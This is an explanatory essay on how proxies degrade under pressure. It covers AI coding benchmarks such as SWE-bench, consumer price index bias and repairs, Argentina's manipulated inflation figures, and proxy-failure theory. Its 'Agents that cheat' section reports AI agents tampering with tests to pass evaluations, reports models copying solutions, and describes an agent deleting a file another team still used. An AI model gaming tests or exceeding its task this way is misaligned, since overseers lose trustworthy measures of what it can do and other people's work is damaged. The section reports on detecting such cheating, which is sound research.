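The reviewers again found tests that were too strict and instructions that left out requirements. They also found instructions that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour and weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A gap this large suggests that "broken" is partly a matter of judgement, though even the lower total for broken tasks is more than a quarter of the benchmark.

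The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

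### Passing tasks that are broken

If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, and any model that scores above 70% must have passed some broken ones. Even a model that passed every sound task would need extra passes to reach 80.3%. The smallest possible number depends on whose count of broken tasks is right:

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
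| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed by a model scoring 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes that weak tests leave unexplained | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests are the most obvious explanation, because a model can pass them with an incomplete repair. But even if the model passed every task in which this was the main fault, at least 26 or 36 passes would remain unexplained. Some of those tasks may have had weak tests as a lesser fault. In others, the model may have guessed what a strict test required by following the style of the surrounding code, which is a real skill. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that were only difficult, or the model may have remembered or copied the fix.

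These explanations imply very different things about the model's ability, and the overall score cannot distinguish between them. Someone would have to read the model's work on each broken task it passed. A buyer also cannot treat 80.3% as a cautious estimate, because strict tests lower the score and weak ones raise it. Without a count of both, even the direction of the error is uncertain.

### An index of saturation

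A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 widely used benchmarks for language models. Their index compares the gap between the best score and the fifth-best with the random error to expect in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of tasks, then

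SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n},

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a benchmark with 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 77%. The standard error is about 0.123, R is 0.24 and the index is 0.94.

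By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with very high values. That count depends heavily on the formula's standard error, which divides by √n instead of the usual n. With n, the index in the example would be 0.26, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. When they tested the index without it, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

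When the researchers considered many features together, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones were less so. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes the number of tasks. With 5,000 tasks and the same two scores, the index in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.83. Adding tasks is still useful when designing a benchmark, because it makes small differences easier to detect. The evidence on age is weaker. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend for age alone was not statistically significant.

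Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a substantial benefit. A private test makes it harder for models to memorise answers, but models that really get better at the task will still saturate it. Akhtar and colleagues consider this kind of saturation good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. SWE-bench Verified, though, levelled off at least partly because its remaining tasks were unfair, which an index based only on scores cannot show.

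### Whether benchmarks wear out faster than they used to

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than five months. Two cases are too few to show that the useful life of benchmarks is getting shorter, and the faults that led OpenAI to stop supporting SWE-bench Pro had been there since its release. OpenAI says that better models have made such faults easier to find, so the difference may be partly due to how soon someone looked for them.

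Some earlier benchmarks also had short useful lives. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the best models exceeded human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, within 18 months of its release. Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks of different ages at a single point in time, but showing that lifetimes are shrinking would require comparing how saturated old and new benchmarks were at the same age. Ulurmak and Kurban chose not to estimate replacement times. Benchmarks can lose their value within two years, but nobody has yet established that this happens sooner than it used to.

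### Agents that cheat

Many coding tests now involve agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files by themselves. In 2026, agents under test sometimes tried to pass by tampering instead of doing the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. An agent can cheat without any wish to deceive. If its training rewarded passing scores, as with the reward models discussed earlier, then any behaviour that produced those scores became more likely.

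In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures cheating. In it, 20 models each carried out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The cheating rate is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Some of the rates below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

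| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so models a few points apart may not really differ, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in some of the companies it compares.

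The rates do not measure what share of any model's coding score is false. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include crossing boundaries that a careful worker would respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using. A model might do that without ever cheating on a coding benchmark, or the reverse.

Even so, differences this large make scores hard to compare. Suppose two models can each solve 70% of a benchmark's problems honestly, and one of them passes half of the rest by cheating. It scores 85%, and its 15-point lead looks like greater ability.

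Cheating is also hard to count, because human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks of an existing coding benchmark so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent could still find others. NIST, the US standards agency, expects cheating to become a larger threat if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat. It wants evaluators to develop common methods for preventing and detecting cheating.

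### Benchmarks as a source of rankings

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they have driven progress despite their faults. He defends them because they are mainly useful for ranking models, and a ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong.

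The image-recognition benchmark ImageNet is a good example. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers beat the other entries by a wide margin, so researchers turned to deep learning. They only needed to know that the network was much better than the alternatives, not exactly how well it would recognise images elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to the early years of SWE-bench. If 82 of the 500 tasks reject every model's answers, a model that solves 80% of the other 418 scores 67%, and one that solves 60% of them scores 50%. Both scores are too low, but they rank the models correctly. The ranking stays correct as long as the faults affect every model about equally, or the differences between models are large enough to outweigh them. By 2026 neither condition could be assumed. Models differed in what they had memorised and in how often they cheated, and the best models' scores were only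 a few tasks apart.

A ranking is also not enough for every use. A company choosing between two coding assistants only needs to know which is better, but OpenAI uses its results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it needs to know what the model can do. Even if every model is ranked correctly, a score that is ten points too low could lead OpenAI to release a model without the right precautions.

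### Who looks after a benchmark

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built benchmarks for AI safety. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias, not coding, but the participants named familiar problems, including leaked test items, saturation and Goodhart's law. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. He assumed that models would soon absorb anything he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each set of data. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

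They blamed the cost and the lack of reward. One had meant to maintain a benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it, so had little reason to continue. The sample was only five people, mostly from the researchers' own professional network, so it cannot show how common this is. Li and colleagues also observe that the field has no settled norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Benchmarks have no equivalent of the version numbers and out-of-date warnings that software libraries use. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that RealToxicityPrompts, a test for offensive output, could no longer separate versions of OpenAI's GPT models by 2023, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024.

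Esposito and Zhang offer an economic explanation for the neglect. The people who maintain a benchmark pay the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a year's upkeep costs $1 million and is worth $5 million to everyone who relies on the scores, but the owner can recover only a tenth of that value. The owner would lose $500,000 on the upkeep, and so doesn't do it. Esposito and Zhang also expect upkeep to become more expensive. A task separates the best models only if it is about as hard as they can manage, so writing new tasks takes ever more expertise. They assume this rising cost in their model, though the assumption is plausible. Finding faults in existing tasks, however, seems to be getting cheaper, since OpenAI could use AI agents for much of its second audit.

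Researchers disagree about how much a benchmark's owner should publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for releasing every task along with each model's answer and score, because a total score doesn't show which tasks have become unreliable. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing tasks still in use destroys their value, and that owners should protect them and publish their procedures instead. SWE-bench provides evidence for both positions, since OpenAI found the unfair tests by looking at results task by task, but the contamination arose because the tasks and fixes were public. An owner could partly satisfy both sides by publishing which numbered tasks each model passed, keeping the text of the tasks secret until the benchmark is retired, and letting independent reviewers inspect it in the meantime.

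OpenAI did much of the work of maintaining SWE-bench, which also ranked its own models. This gave it more reason to look for unfair failures than for undeserved passes, and its first audit examined only tasks that its model often failed. However, OpenAI did publish evidence against its own model's score, and its second audit counted weak tests as well as strict ones. An organisation that doesn't sell models would still be a better choice to maintain the benchmark.

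### Coding tests in use now

OpenAI did not name a successor when it gave up on SWE-bench Pro. It asked for new benchmarks with tasks that experienced developers write specifically for them, rather than tasks collected from old projects. In August 2026, Efroni described Terminal Bench, the benchmark in which he planted his shortcuts, as a leading test of coding and other work that agents do by typing commands.

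In February, OpenAI had already pointed to GDPval, a broader test of professional work, as a model for future benchmarks. Experts write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the answers. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, and reviewers can accept a correct solution that the task's author did not foresee. But human grading takes far more labour than running automatic tests, and the reviewers have to agree on what counts as good work.

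## Keeping the consumer price index accurate

Most people who build AI benchmarks lack the money to maintain them and have little reason to. The US consumer price index (CPI), the country's best-known measure of inflation, has by contrast had a permanent staff and a programme of revisions for decades. Shops set prices to make money and have no interest in moving the index, so its main problem has been drift, as people change what they buy and where they buy it, and products improve.

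### Prices and the cost of living

The consumer price index (CPI) measures the average change in the prices consumers pay for a representative basket of goods and services. According to *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook, governments use the index to adjust benefits and tax brackets, while employers and landlords use it to adjust wages and rents. These users mostly want to know how much more money people need to live as well as they did before, which is what economists call a cost-of-living index. Nobody can observe a standard of living directly, so the Bureau describes the CPI as only an approximation to such an index.

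The bureau gets the contents of the basket from surveys of household spending. Its staff then collect about 100,000 prices a month for goods and services, and about 8,000 rents, mostly by visiting or telephoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). In its simplest form, the index multiplies each item's price change by its share of spending in the base period and adds up the results:

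index = Σ w_i × (new price of i / old price of i).

Suppose a household buys ten cups of coffee and ten cups of tea a week at $1 each, and coffee then doubles in price. The old basket now costs $30 instead of $20, so the index rises by 50%. But the household can drink less coffee and more tea. Suppose it is equally happy with any two baskets in which the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas is the same, which is 100 for the old basket. With $28.28 it can buy 7.07 coffees and 14.14 teas, which also multiply to 100. Its cost of living has risen by only 41%, so the index overstates the increase by about nine percentage points, an error called substitution bias.

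The bias is much smaller for ordinary price changes. If coffee had gone up by 10%, the fixed basket would have cost 5% more and the household would have needed 4.9% more. The error grows roughly with the square of the change in relative prices, so leaving a basket unchanged for ten years causes a much larger error than leaving it for one.

A fixed basket also misses changes in where people shop. If shoppers switch from a corner shop that charges $4 for cereal to a superstore that charges $3, they save a quarter of the price, but the index misses the saving because the bureau compares prices only within the same shop. New products can also enter the index late. Video recorders and mobile phones were added to the CPI a decade or more after they had become common, and by then their prices had fallen by at least 80%.

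### The Boskin Commission

In 1995 the US Senate Finance Committee appointed a group of economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, to estimate how far the CPI was from a true cost-of-living index. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. At that rate, a pension linked to the index would be about 24% higher after 20 years than needed to keep up with the cost of living. The commission cited an estimate that the bias would add $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

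Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, gives the breakdown. Gordon had been one of the commission's members.

| Source of bias | Example | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between categories | From apples to bananas | 0.15 |
| Substitution within a category | From one variety of apple to another | 0.25 |
| Change of outlet | From a corner shop to a discount store | 0.10 |
| Quality change and new products | Better televisions, the first mobile phones | 0.60 |
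| Total | | 1.10 |

Few critics disputed the figures for substitution, many of which were based on the bureau's own research. They focused on the figures for quality, which made up more than half of the total estimated bias. The commission had divided spending into 27 categories and assigned each a quality bias, ranging from zero for eight of them to 5.6 percentage points a year for appliances and electronics. It had no budget for new research, so where no study existed it extrapolated from related goods, for example from computers to electronic toys.

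Critics at the bureau and elsewhere called this guesswork. They also said the commission had paid too little attention to products that had got worse and given too little credit for the quality adjustments already in the index. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought these adjustments were too large, perhaps by as much as the commission thought they were too small. Other economists thought the commission had been too cautious, because it had put no value on the benefit of entirely new products.

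Gordon replies that assuming zero bias wherever nobody has looked is just as subjective as extrapolating. That is a good argument against assuming zero, but it doesn't show that 0.6 was right. Gordon's own later research found that the index had understated inflation in clothing and rents for much of the twentieth century, which would reduce the 0.6 estimate to 0.4. The critics were therefore right that errors in quality adjustment can go either way.

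The less controversial part of the estimate turned out to be further off. Later data suggested that substitution between categories had caused much more bias than the commission thought, and Gordon's revised estimate of the total bias for 1995–96 is 1.2 to 1.3 points. If the figures for outlets and for substitution within categories were right, his total implies that substitution between categories accounted for about half a point, not the commission's 0.15.

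### What each repair corrects

The bureau told Congress in 1997 that it accepted a cost-of-living index as its objective, according to the National Academies. It had already begun to change its methods. GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a review by Congress's auditors, lists seven changes that affected the calculation between December 1996 and June 1999.

One of these changes dealt with substitution within a category. Since January 1999, the bureau has combined most prices for similar items with a geometric mean, which multiplies the price changes together instead of adding them:

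index = Π (new price of i / old price of i)^(w_i).

If coffee and tea were varieties of one product, the geometric mean would give √2 × √1, or 1.41, which is correct for the household above. The formula assumes that people keep spending the same share of their money on each item. A household that cannot switch still needs $30, so the geometric mean is too low for it. The bureau raised this objection about medicines, since a patient cannot switch to another drug just because it is cheaper. Gordon notes that medicines made up only 1.2% of the index. The bureau kept the older formula for some categories where people cannot easily switch.

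Updating the weights corrects a different error. Once coffee has doubled in price, it makes up two-thirds of the cost of the old basket, although the household now spends only half of its drinks budget on it. If coffee then rises by another 10%, the old basket goes up by 6.7%, while one with current weights goes up by 5%. Until the end of 1997, the bureau used weights based on spending in 1982–84. It began updating the weights every two years in 2002 and every year in 2023. This is scheduled recalibration, like the weekly refitting of ARGO but much less frequent. The spending data are still about two years old when new weights take effect, because the surveys take time to process.

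Quality adjustment is meant to separate a better product from a higher price. Suppose a $600 laptop disappears from a shop and its replacement costs $660 but has more memory. The bureau might compare the prices of many models and estimate that the extra memory is worth $50. It would then compare $610 with $600 and record a rise of 1.7% instead of 10%. If buyers would pay only $20 for the memory, the right figure is 6.7%. This error is hard to detect because nobody observes what a feature is worth to people who had no choice but to buy it.

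None of these changes fully accounts for substitution between categories. To address this, the bureau has published a separate chained index since August 2002, which uses the same prices as the main CPI but a different formula and different weights. The formula weights each item's price change by the average of the item's spending shares before and after the change, so it takes account of what people switched to. The index needs spending data for the current month, which arrive late, so the bureau publishes an early estimate and revises it as the data come in. In 2017, Congress chose the chained index for adjusting tax brackets but left Social Security pensions on the older type of index.

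Gordon estimated that these and other improvements had reduced the overstatement to about 0.8 percentage points a year by 2006, or at least 1.0 after allowing for new products and longer lives. The estimate is old and comes from a member of the commission, but it suggests that ten years of improvements had removed only about a third of the bias. The commission had also been astonished by how many prices the bureau collected for ordinary goods like bananas, compared with fast-changing products like mobile phones. Collecting many banana prices does little to prevent drift, because bananas have changed little since 1980.

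### Linking a new series to the old one

When the bureau changes the basket, it has to avoid a jump in the index that has nothing to do with prices. It does this by pricing the new basket in a month that the old series also covers. Suppose the index stands at 300 in December under the old method, and the new basket costs $400 in December and $404 in January. The January index is

300 × 404 / 400 = 303.

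When the consumer price index switches to a new basket of goods, it keeps its current level and then follows changes in the new basket's price. The difference in cost between the old and new baskets therefore doesn't affect the index. But if the index stands at 300 at the switch, that 300 still includes every error made under the old method.

Leaving past errors in the index uncorrected can be expensive, as a change in the treatment of housing shows. Until the early 1980s, the bureau measured homeowners' costs from house prices, mortgage interest and similar expenses. It then switched to estimating the rent that owners would pay for their own homes, which the Boskin Commission considered an improvement. The version of the index used to adjust Social Security pensions adopted the new method in 1985, but the bureau did not correct the earlier years. As a result, that version stayed 4.7% higher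 than if the new method had been used throughout. The US Treasury estimated that Social Security had overpaid by $8.76 billion in 1983 alone, and that by 1996 the error had added $271 billion to the federal debt, including interest.

The bureau never revises the main monthly index for a change of method, because people have already signed contracts and received pensions based on the published figures. As a result, the long series mixes different methods. If a new formula lowers measured inflation by 0.2 percentage points, a fall in the published rate from 2.0% to 1.8% may come entirely from the new formula.

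The commission proposed two indexes, a monthly one that stays fixed once published and an annual one whose past values the bureau would revise whenever its methods improved. The bureau now publishes a research series that applies current methods to prices since 1978. Economists can use it to compare inflation in different decades, while contracts refer to the unrevised index. This seems the best available compromise, but with every improvement the bureau must still choose between accuracy now and comparability with the past in the index that most people use.

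### Cuts to price collection in 2025

All these repairs depend on collecting prices. In April 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting them in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, and in June it stopped in Buffalo, New York. It also suspended collection for an average of about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas. The bureau made these cuts to match the work to its available resources, according to its *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025).

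The bureau tested the effect by recalculating the index from January 2019 to May 2025 without the three cities. The 12-month inflation rate was the same in 52 of the 77 months, 0.1 points higher in 14 and 0.1 points lower in 11. This suggests that losing the three cities made little difference, but the test did not include the 15% cut everywhere else, which probably removed many more prices. The bureau also did not measure the effect on its figures for individual regions and products, where each missing price matters more because there are fewer to average.

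When a price is missing, the bureau estimates it from other prices, a process called imputation. Its preferred method, home-cell imputation, uses prices for the same kind of item in the same area, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation* (2025) explains. If there are too few of those, the bureau uses different-cell imputation, which draws on a wider area or a less similar item. Different-cell imputation supplied 9% of imputed prices in February 2025, 32% in July and 36% in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025).

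The share has not come down since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) puts it between 37% and 40% in every month from December 2025 to October 2026, when it was 38%. These are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices in the index. More than a year after a cut that officials described as temporary, the bureau was still using its second-best method about four times as often as before.

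Some of the decline in data quality is much older. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026), in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter*, report that about 40% of observations in the housing survey are now missing because nobody responded. The bureau fills these gaps with the average for homes with similar rents, but other characteristics also predict who fails to respond, so the estimates may be biased. The Congressional Research Service suggests that falling response rates may have done little harm, because revisions have not become larger. But the bureau doesn't revise the main CPI, so that argument doesn't apply to it.

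### The missing month

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no survey prices for October. For most goods and services, it assumed that October prices were the same as September's, as its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* describes. The error was short-lived because the November index captured the change over both months, although price collection for November did not begin until the 14th.

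The error in rents lasted longer. The bureau divides rented homes into six groups and surveys one group each month, so it surveys each home twice a year. It converts the six-month change into a monthly one by taking the sixth root. If rents in the October group had risen by 1.8% since April, the rent index should have gone up by about 0.3% in October. But the bureau copied April's rents forward, so the index didn't change. Over the following months the bureau surveyed the other groups as usual, but the index stayed 0.3% too low. When staff next surveyed the October group, in April 2026, they found a whole year's increase, and the index went up by about 0.6% in one month to catch up.

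The bureau later tried several other ways of filling the gap. By those estimates, annual inflation in rents and in the rental value of owners' homes had been understated by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points from October to March, and was correct again in April. These items make up about a third of the index, so overall inflation would have been understated by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

The bureau knew that carrying prices forward understates inflation when prices are rising. It used the method anyway because its published rules required it when no comparable prices existed, and because improvising a better one could have been "perceived as manipulating the data". A new method would also have needed a period of public comment. The bureau accepted a known, temporary error to keep last-minute judgement out of the calculation. This was probably the right decision, but a rule written in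 advance for a completely missing month would have avoided the dilemma.

The shutdown also interrupted the household spending survey in October and November 2025. Data from the survey feed into the 2027 weights and the final version of the 2025 chained index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys* reports that the bureau consulted two panels of experts, then decided to adjust the survey's weights to make up for the missing households. The chained index uses a more accurate formula than the main index, but one of the panels pointed out that the gap affects it more because it uses monthly weights. Spending in a given month is hard to estimate without data from that month. The main index uses annual weights, so the gap affects it less.

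Prices rose by 0.4% in October 2026, after rising by 0.6% in September, but the government could not publish an annual inflation rate for October because it had no October 2025 index for comparison (CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026)). The latest annual rate is 3.7%, for September 2026, according to The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026). The November figures, due on 10 December, can again be compared with the same month a year earlier.

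The bureau is still short of money to maintain the index. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that staffing cuts have hit the bureau hard and that experts expect replacing the lost expertise to take time.

### Argentina's two inflation rates

The American bureau followed its own rules but had too few prices, whereas Argentina's government interfered with its index. Early in 2007 it replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, and published inflation soon fell well below what shoppers and private economists were seeing. The government had several reasons to prefer a low figure, including that it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index.

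The economist Alberto Cavallo built an independent price index to check the official one, using software that recorded the prices of thousands of products on supermarket websites every day. Between October 2007 and March 2011, online prices in Argentina rose by about 20% a year, while the official index rose by about 8%. At those rates, a bond linked to the official index would lose 27% of its real value in three years.

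Online supermarket prices leave out rents and most services, so they could have risen faster than the general price level even if the official index was accurate. To test this, Cavallo did the same calculation for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In all four, the online index stayed close to the official one, so the method itself is very unlikely to have produced the twelve-point gap in Argentina. The gap may even understate the error in Argentina's official index, because the government also pressed supermarkets to hold their prices down.

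Cavallo's index worked as an audit measure because the government could not control it. The prices it used were public, and Cavallo was based in the United States. Economists inside Argentina were easier to silence, and in 2011 the government began fining firms that published their own inflation estimates. To get around the fines, opposition members of congress published an average of the private estimates under their own names.

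Updating the weights more often or using a better formula guards against drift, but these repairs assume that the people who run the index want it to be accurate, so they would not have solved Argentina's problem. The government introduced a new nationwide index in early 2014, after the International Monetary Fund had censured it for inaccurate data, but official inflation for that year was 23.9%, while private estimates averaged about 38%. The gap closed only after a new government took office in December 2015, suspended the old index and rebuilt the statistics institute.

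Independence protects an index from its owner. It depends on a head whom the government cannot easily dismiss for an unwelcome number, methods fixed and published in advance, and outsiders free to check the result. The first of these protections weakened in the United States in August 2025, when the president removed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a disappointing employment report. *Consequences of austerity*, a critical analysis from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, accuses the administration of working to reduce the statistical agencies' independence as well as their funding. Nobody has shown that anyone has tampered with the CPI, but the more prices the bureau has to estimate, the harder it is for an outsider to tell an honest error from interference.

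## Whether every proxy under pressure must fail

Whether a proxy fails under pressure depends on how hard people optimise it, what it leaves out and how good things were at the start. Some proxies have stayed useful even though a great deal depends on them. Drug companies profit from lowering blood pressure, and blood pressure is still a good guide to the risk of stroke. Some researchers argue that rewarding any imperfect proxy creates a pressure towards failure, and one theorem seems to show that enough optimisation always does harm, but neither argument makes failure inevitable.

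### The argument that failure is built in

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear in the city, and some people bred rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this episode to introduce their argument that whenever someone rewards or selects others by an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

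John and colleagues give two conditions for this pressure. The proxy must have consequences for whoever it measures, and there must be ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal. Once a reward depends on the proxy, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which often does nothing for the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it, because natural selection, or an algorithm that tries random variations, will also find such shortcuts and keep them. They expect more complex systems to offer more shortcuts, though they say this still needs rigorous testing.

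They also doubt that people can do without proxies. The officials in Hanoi could not have kept a continuous count of the city's rats, and even with a perfect count, they would not have known which residents to pay.

John and colleagues claim that there is a pressure toward proxy failure, which other forces can counteract. They use "proxy failure" for any divergence between a proxy and its goal, including a partial one. Their claim is therefore easier to defend than Strathern's wording, and less alarming.

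### What keeps failure partial

Some proxies are hard to improve without advancing the goal. Biologists call such a trait an index signal. The amount of HIV in the blood comes close to being one, because it directly measures the cause of the disease.

A proxy can also remain informative while it inflates. If every school raises its marks by ten points, employers can still compare applicants, at least until the best pupils reach the top of the scale. Inflation is hard for one institution to stop alone. When Princeton University tried, no other university followed, students ranked Princeton lower, and it gave up.

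Pressure on whoever uses the proxy can also limit the damage. Suppose a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, and they cut calls short to fit in more. Sales and profits fall, so the managers have to change the rule or risk bankruptcy. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory, which had no customers who could put it out of business. It made millions of flimsy nails when rewarded for the number of nails, and a single immense nail when rewarded for their weight.

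This constraint protects only the goals of those who can enforce them. Competition did not stop European carmakers from widening the gap between laboratory and road emissions, because low official values reduced their customers' taxes. Universities may also be weakly constrained. *Proxy failure in academia* (2024), one of 20 commentaries published with the article, describes "predatory proxies that devour the goal itself" and outsiders who exploit academics' proxies.

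### Whether aligned goals solve the problem

In *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment*, the psychologist Burns (2024) replies that the trouble often comes from conflicting goals and not from the proxy. His example is a rule for choosing the treatment for heart attack patients, based on at most three yes-or-no questions about heart rate, age and blood pressure. The answers are a proxy for what the patient needs. But doctors and hospitals both want to treat the patients who will benefit, so the doctors have no reason to game the rule, and using it does not make it worse. Burns thinks even the rat tails might have worked reasonably well if the residents had cared as much as the officials about reducing the number of rats.

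This is a good answer to adversarial failure, but it doesn't cover the other kinds. The doctors who prescribed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide wanted their patients to live, but the drugs still caused more deaths. Google's flu estimates also went wrong, and that didn't require anyone to want them higher.

Goals are also hard to align through better rules alone. In another commentary, the management scholar Moldoveanu describes a salesperson who earns a commission of 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. If she sells $4 million evenly over a year, she earns $400,000. If she arranges for all the sales to close in one quarter, she earns $650,000. The company can close this loophole, but Moldoveanu expects her to find others, because she knows the job better than the company does and was hired for that knowledge.

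A flat commission of 10% would pay her $400,000 either way, so she would gain nothing by moving the sales. An employer could also keep the criteria vague to make them harder to game, but the biologist Haig notes that clear criteria protect employees from corrupt decisions by the people who judge them.

Whether a proxy has failed also depends on the goal. John and colleagues discuss peahens that choose mates by their tails, even though a large tail can make a peacock less healthy. If the goal is healthy chicks, the tail is a poor proxy. But Nonacs (2024) argues in *The cost of success or failure for proxy signals in ecological problems* that the evolutionary goal is many grandchildren. Sons with large tails attract more mates, so the tail is an accurate guide to that goal.

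### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

People with the same goal can still do harm if their proxy leaves out part of what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features, such as the amount of happiness or beauty. Every feature has a lowest possible level, and raising any feature uses up limited resources. The true value depends on all the features, but the proxy includes only some of them. They prove that raising the proxy as far as the resources allow drives every omitted feature to its lowest level.

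The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), sets out the proof:

1. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum, but one omitted feature is still above its lowest level.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on the feature, and part of the budget becomes free.
3. Spend the freed budget on a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy rises.
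4. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, which contradicts the first step.

A university department that counts only publications has no reason to spend time making each paper original or significant, because it can always spend that time on another variation of the same paper.

The theorem assumes that omitted features always use up some of the budget, which is not always true in practice. A school that cares only about test scores still has a reason to let its pupils sleep, because tired pupils do worse in tests. The features most at risk are those that compete with the proxy for time or money.

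Driving an omitted feature to its lowest level is not always bad, either. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. If neither feature can go below zero, maximising the proxy means spending the whole budget on y. This leaves x at zero but gives a true value of 10, the highest possible.

Adding more measures leaves fewer features at risk of being neglected. Browning and Veit, who study animal welfare, say their field relied on signs of stress for so long that it overlooked whether animals had any good experiences. They think a few well-chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could be stable. Neth agrees that several proxies can help, but points out that they still leave out anything nobody can measure.

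### The same proxy from two starting points

Neth's main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, but only happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is x. The possible combinations are those with

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The best combination has x and y both equal to about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising x alone pushes y down to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if the starting point is (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it is (2, 2).

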